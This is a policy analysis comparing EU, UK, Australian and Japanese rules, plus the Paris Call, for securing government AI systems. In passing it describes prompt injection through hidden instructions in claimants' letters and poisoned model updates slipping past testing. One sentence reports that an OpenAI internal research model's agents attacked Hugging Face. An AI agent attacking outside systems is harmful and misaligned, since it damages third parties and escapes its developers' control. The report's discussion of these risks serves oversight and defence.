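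On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups on AI's security risks. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, points out that CISA is not part of it. The group that talks to AI companies therefore excludes the agency with the most direct authority over civilian networks. The White House could reply that the task force only coordinates and that CISA keeps its legal powers, but the task force would still have to get CISA's knowledge secondhand.

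Staff shortages affect both FedRAMP's mandatory checks and the Pentagon's voluntary tenets for responsible AI. Some binding rules need few experts, since software can check whether an agency met a patching deadline. Voluntary review needs more experts, because officials have to interpret test results that the company may understand better than they do.

Executive Order 14409 told the government's personnel office to expand cybersecurity hiring, and NSPM-11 ordered a reserve of outside AI experts whom the national security agencies could call on. Small Wars Journal expects slow security clearances, conflicts over intellectual property and higher private-sector pay to hinder recruitment. It also describes an arrangement in which cleared Anthropic specialists work inside the NSA, helping to evaluate commercial models and strengthen their security. Engineers on loan from companies bring knowledge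 the government lacks, but they may end up assessing products made by their employer or its rivals. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, which was defending its designation of Anthropic in court at the time.

That court case raised doubts about how much even well-staffed overseers can detect. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it by comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Government lawyers feared that a poisoned update could get through anyway, but they conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. If they are right about the limits of testing, excluding Anthropic does not solve the problem, because the Pentagon would also have to trust its other suppliers' updates.

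## How have the EU, the UK, Australia and Japan chosen?

The EU, the UK, Australia and Japan differ in how many security terms they set before an agency signs a contract, and in who those terms apply to. The EU has written security duties for AI companies into law. The UK, Australia and Japan have mostly given orders to their own departments and tried to influence the companies through advice and agreements.

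### The EU: duties for companies, with a long wait

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 1, 2024, but its duties begin in stages, and many depend on what a system is for. The Act's list of "high-risk" purposes includes judging whether people qualify for public benefits, so a chatbot that ranked or decided claims would be high-risk. A chatbot that only tidied caseworkers' letters could avoid that classification if it did not profile claimants. The supplier makes the initial judgment and must record its reasons.

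Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The attacks it names include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A claimant's letter with hidden instructions fits the second description reasonably well, although the article does not mention prompt injection by name. The article sets no fixed threshold, and protection only has to be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail, but Europe's standards bodies fell behind schedule, and the European Commission gave this as a main reason for asking for more time.

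The amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the high-risk duties. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before they were due to start, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems, including those used for access to essential services. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028, as the date for AI built into regulated products. As of December 5, 2026, no supplier has to comply with Article 15.

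Systems already in use get even longer to comply. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an existing high-risk system generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly. The rule is stricter for government than for private companies, because suppliers and public authorities must bring systems intended for public authorities into line by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. A French benefits office that started using a high-risk chatbot in November 2027, a month before the duties begin, could have more than two and a half years to comply, while an office that bought a new product in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. A supplier that replaced the underlying model in 2028 might bring the first office's deadline forward, but only if the replacement counted as a significant design change, which the supplier would have a reason to dispute.

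For most high-risk purposes, the supplier checks its own system before sale, and national authorities can inspect it afterwards. A supplier that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions up to €750,000 for this kind of breach.

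The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, so the Act would probably cover a defence ministry's assistant for sorting job applications but not its intelligence tools. Member states set their own security rules for those tools.

### The EU's rules for the models underneath

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act says have "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can check that number themselves, which they cannot do with the NSA's classified threshold for covered models. But the number measures the computation used in training rather than the resulting ability, so an efficiently trained model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The Commission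 can add such a model to the group on other grounds, including its capabilities.

The EU requires developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers must also report serious incidents and adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on. They therefore have a legal duty to guard model weights against theft, which the Pentagon has not yet put into its suppliers' contracts. The EU duty applies whoever buys the model, so a small town council that uses a covered model through a reseller benefits without having negotiated anything.

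The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and ask developers to restrict or withdraw them. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company with €20 billion in sales could owe up to €600 million, far above California's $1 million. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, reported in May that the political deal on the amendment left the August 2, 2026, start of the office's enforcement powers unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the final text expanded the office's role. National Law Review warns organisations not to mistake the postponement for a broad pause. The office has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it uses them.

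A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet the duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that declines still has to comply with the Act and show how it does so. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that sign that chapter agree to say which attackers their security is meant to stop and to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days of learning of it.

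The Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, so they may not have covered the internal research model that OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. An agency would also have no contract with the developer covering such a model.

### The EU's rules for its own institutions

In addition to the AI Act, the EU's own institutions must follow Regulation 2023/2841, which covers ordinary network security and took effect in January 2024. Each institution must have a security risk-management framework, assess its cybersecurity maturity at least every two years and adopt a cybersecurity plan. It must warn CERT-EU, the institutions' shared response team, within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The regulation does not cover systems that handle EU classified information.

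A board drawn mainly from the institutions monitors compliance. It can warn an institution, call for an audit and, in a serious case, advise others to suspend data flows to that institution, but it cannot impose fines. The regulation followed a 2022 report in which the European Court of Auditors found that the institutions' preparedness did not match the threats they faced.

The EU has also tried to speed adoption. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy, from October 2025, urges companies and public bodies to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions, and the Omnibus removes an obstacle by postponing the high-risk duties. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, opposed the wider Omnibus package as deregulation. Suppliers can fairly reply that they could hardly prove compliance with standards that did not exist. But the delay covers the years when agencies are choosing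 products they may keep for a decade. FedRAMP's experience with Microsoft suggests that it is hard to refuse a product agencies already depend on.

### The UK: a voluntary code that became a European standard

The UK has no equivalent of Article 15. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles include designing systems for security, keeping humans responsible for them, and securing the supply chain, according to Business Wales' *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. After organisations asked for practical help, the government commissioned an implementation guide from security architect John Sotiropoulos, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

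Parts of the code address problems that the US rules mostly leave to contracts. It recommends that developers treat a major update to an AI system as a new model and repeat their security tests. It also recommends that they help customers evaluate changes, for instance by offering a preview or keeping older versions available. A benefits office whose supplier did this could test the new model with planted letters before caseworkers used it. But no department can count on its supplier to follow the code unless the contract requires it.

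DSIT and the NCSC submitted the UK's voluntary code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, which used it as a basis for EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI. ETSI released the standard in December 2025, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), and AI Standards Hub reports that it has been adopted as a European Norm. National standards bodies must therefore adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards, but companies do not have to follow it. Meeting the standard does not prove compliance with the AI Act unless the Commission formally cites it for that purpose. Government departments in the UK or France, for example, can still name it in a tender, which is easier than writing the code's 13 principles into a contract.

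The UK government presented the code as a way to support AI adoption. According to techUK's *Government responds to call for views*, the code is meant to give businesses and public services the confidence to use AI safely.

### What binds British departments

Central government departments have compulsory security requirements of their own, which were not written for AI. Under GovAssure, a programme that began in 2023, departments assess their most important systems against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, and an independent reviewer checks the result. The framework sets outcomes, such as controlling who can access a system, and leaves the methods to the department. Departments must also follow the government's Secure by Design policy when they build or buy digital services.

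The National Audit Office (NAO), Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *Government cyber resilience* (2025) that independent reviews of 58 critical systems had found significant gaps. In March 2024, departments were running at least 228 older "legacy" systems, about half of which had no fully funded plan for repair. One in three cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. A department could meet every principle of the AI code and still have all of these weaknesses.

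A UK department that falls short on cybersecurity faces few automatic consequences. Its most senior civil servant answers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which can embarrass the department but not fine it. The Information Commissioner can fine public bodies that lose personal data, and in 2023 fined the Ministry of Defence £350,000 over an email that exposed Afghans seeking relocation. But the Commissioner generally prefers to reprimand public bodies. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, put duties on companies that supply important services but not on central departments. In January 2026, the government announced a separate action plan for departments, with more than £210 million and a central cyber unit.

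### Agreements between the UK and AI companies

The UK government has signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. In these non-binding agreements, the parties promise to cooperate on using AI in public services and on security research. Foxglove, a technology and rights campaign group, called the OpenAI memorandum vague. The agreements set no deadline for fixing security flaws and no limit on what a supplier may do with public data.

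AISI's tests also depend largely on the developers' consent. They have produced more public information than the American review because AISI published its Zero Energy results, which officials in any country can read. The institute can afford this work, with an annual budget about eight times the roughly $10 million its US counterpart gets, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

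Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants stronger controls, but so far mainly through international agreement. On November 30 he told the Liaison Committee, which consists of parliamentary committee chairs, that Britain would seek a "Manchester compact" on AI during its G20 presidency next year. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by the MP who questioned him, notes that a committee report on AI safety had set out many of the same principles two weeks earlier. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He has "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, it says, but they could refuse without breaking British law.

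### Australia: a compulsory policy without a penalty

Australia also binds its agencies rather than its suppliers, but its main AI document is compulsory for agencies. Version 2.0 of the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) replaced the September 2024 version on December 15, 2025. With some exceptions, it applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, broadly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the national government. Information Age's *Government agencies to outline AI use* reported that the first version left out Defence and the intelligence agencies.

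Australian government agencies must assess the risk of each proposed use of AI while designing it, and report high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), according to APS Academy's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*. ACS (2025), the professional body for Australia's technology workers, adds that a designated board or senior executive must govern each high-risk use and review it every year. All staff must complete AI training within 12 months, which would mean by December 15, 2026, if the period runs from the policy's start date. Early experiments are exempt as long as they do not introduce security or privacy risks. This condition matters because attackers could exploit a trial chatbot with access to real case files just as they could a finished one.

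The policy contains few technical security rules because it is meant to complement existing frameworks without duplicating them. The technical rules come from the Protective Security Policy Framework, which the Department of Home Affairs updates each year. Release 2025, from July 2025, covers the handling of classified information, staff vetting and technical security. Agencies must reach the second of three maturity levels on the "Essential Eight", a list of basic defences such as prompt patching, and report their progress each year.

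Home Affairs can also issue directions that agencies must follow. In February 2025, it ordered them to remove DeepSeek's products from government systems. As with CISA's directives, agencies that are slow to comply face no fine.

The patching rules have a mixed record. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals-intelligence agency, reported that only 15% of the entities it surveyed reached the required level across all eight defences in 2024, down from 25% in 2023. The agency toughened the standard in November 2023, so some of the fall reflects a harder test rather than worse security. Scores on a good test for chatbots could also fall while defences improved, because its writers would have to keep adding new attacks.

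In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office reported on the tax office's use of AI. It judged the governance arrangements only partly effective and found that about three quarters of the AI models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment, which the tax office's own policy required. Most of the models were older and simpler than frontier AI, but the finding is still relevant to the newer policy, which also relies on agencies to carry out assessments.

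Public statements are another weak check. Agencies must publish an account of how they use AI. ANU Cybernetics' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, part of an outside tracker of these accounts, marks template language in a statement that nine other agencies also use. Sharing a statement may be sensible when one department supplies the technology to all of them, but readers learn little from it about how each agency controls what its assistant can open.

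The policy is explicitly meant to enable "accelerated and sustainable adoption" of AI, and a government plan of November 2025 promised every public servant training and access to generative AI tools. Parliament's public accounts committee titled its 2025 report on public-sector AI *Proceed with Caution*.

### Japan: a procurement guideline with a checklist

Japan's approach is closest to writing one set of good contract terms for every ministry. The Digital Agency's *Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026) reached version 2.0 on June 12, 2026, replacing a first edition from May 2025. The new version took effect on September 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for procurement and utilisation of generative AI*. The entry in the OECD's international database of AI policies, *Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and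 Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), describes a framework that requires each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer and assess the risks of each generative AI system.

The 2025 edition asked four things about a proposed system to judge whether it might be high-risk:

- who would use it, and how widely
- how much the work could tolerate mistakes
- whether the system would learn from confidential or personal information
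- whether officials would check its output before anyone acted on it

The benefits chatbot would raise concern on the second point and possibly the third. If caseworkers read each draft, it would do better on the fourth. None of the four covers what files or tools a hijacked system could reach, so a ministry would have to identify that risk another way. The revised guideline comes with an updated assessment sheet for high-risk uses, which the Digital Agency's *23rd Meeting for the Promotion of a Digital Society Executive Meeting* (2026) lists among the approved documents.

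Ministries send periodic reports on their generative AI systems to an advisory board, as the Digital Agency's *The 3rd Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* shows. At the same meeting, the board discussed proposed changes to the guideline, so the reports could directly inform the next version. An advisory board can recommend changes, but it is not an auditor with the power to examine a system itself.

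Hamamoto (2026), *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*, is based on a reading of all 64 pages of the guideline. The article's most useful finding is that the procurement checklist treats the ability to swap the model later as a baseline requirement. A ministry with that ability could leave a supplier whose model proves easy to hijack, or replace a model that goes offline, as Anthropic's did in June. Hamamoto also notes that the guideline never uses the word "region" to fix where data must sit, though it may control data in other terms. Hamamoto is a columnist at Timewell, a Japanese company that sells AI products to companies with similar concerns.

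Under the Basic Act on Cybersecurity, Japan's government sets common standards that define the ordinary security duties of all ministries. Ministries in principle choose cloud services from the list of ISMAP, a programme with a similar role to FedRAMP. In August 2023, the national cybersecurity centre, which wrote the common standards, disclosed that intruders had probably taken email data from its own system over about eight months.

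*The Guideline for Japanese Governments' Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (Digital Agency, 2025) describes its first edition as a way to encourage use across government while managing risk. The Digital Agency has also built its own assistant, Gennai, and planned to extend it to more than 100,000 officials. Developers have few direct legal duties, since the national AI law that took full effect in September 2025 contains no penalties.

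### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, several governments and AI companies signed a voluntary declaration at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer responsibility for harm, and shared warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. The AI Act may not cover those stages because its duties are tied to placing a model on the market.

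Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the text sets no common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to its contents but told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, that such pledges fail without regulators to follow them up. One clause commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. That could require a lot in France, where the AI Act applies, and very little in a country whose authorities have set no standard.

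The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. The list was open to new endorsements, so the UK may have joined late. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms only that Burnham took part in the meeting.

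Japan's entry looks like a mistake. Chief cabinet secretary Minoru Kihara said Tokyo had decided not to sign because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach, according to El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, also reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi did not sign the document. Australia is on neither list. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussion.

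The declaration gives purchasing agencies no rights, but they could benefit if the signatories keep their promise to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. An official comparing two chatbots could then look up both models in one place.

### The four governments compared

The table shows the main instruments and their position on December 5, 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who checks | What follows a failure |
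|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems) | Suppliers of high-risk systems, except for exclusively military or national-security use | Protection against attacks, in proportion to the risk | Usually the supplier first, then national authorities | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Testing, incident reports, security for the model and its infrastructure | The Commission's AI Office | The same maximum fine; possible restriction or withdrawal |
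| EU Regulation 2023/2841 (in force) | EU institutions | Risk management, security plans, incident reports | A board drawn mainly from the institutions | Warnings and audits; no fine |
| UK AI security code and EN 304 223 (published) | Nobody, unless a contract includes them | 13 principles for secure AI | Whoever adopts them | Nothing, or the contract's remedies |
| UK departmental security requirements (in force) | Central government departments | Security outcomes set by the NCSC's framework | Independent reviewers; the NAO | Criticism in Parliament; no fine under the programme |
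| UK agreements with AI companies (in force) | Nobody in law | Cooperation and information sharing | The two sides | Nothing |
| Australian AI policy, version 2.0 (in force) | Most national departments and agencies | Risk assessment, named owners, staff training | The agencies themselves; DTA receives reports of high-risk uses | Criticism by auditors; no fine |
| Australian protective security framework (in force) | National departments and agencies | Basic defences, yearly reports, compliance with directions | Largely the agencies themselves; Home Affairs collects the reports | Pressure from ministers and auditors; no fine |
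| Japanese AI guideline, version 2.0 (in force) | National ministries | A chief AI officer, risk assessment, procurement checks | The ministries; an advisory board reviews reports | Advice to the ministry; no fine |
| Paris Call (signed November 9) | Nobody in law | Shared evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident warnings | No one with power to enforce it | Damage to reputation |
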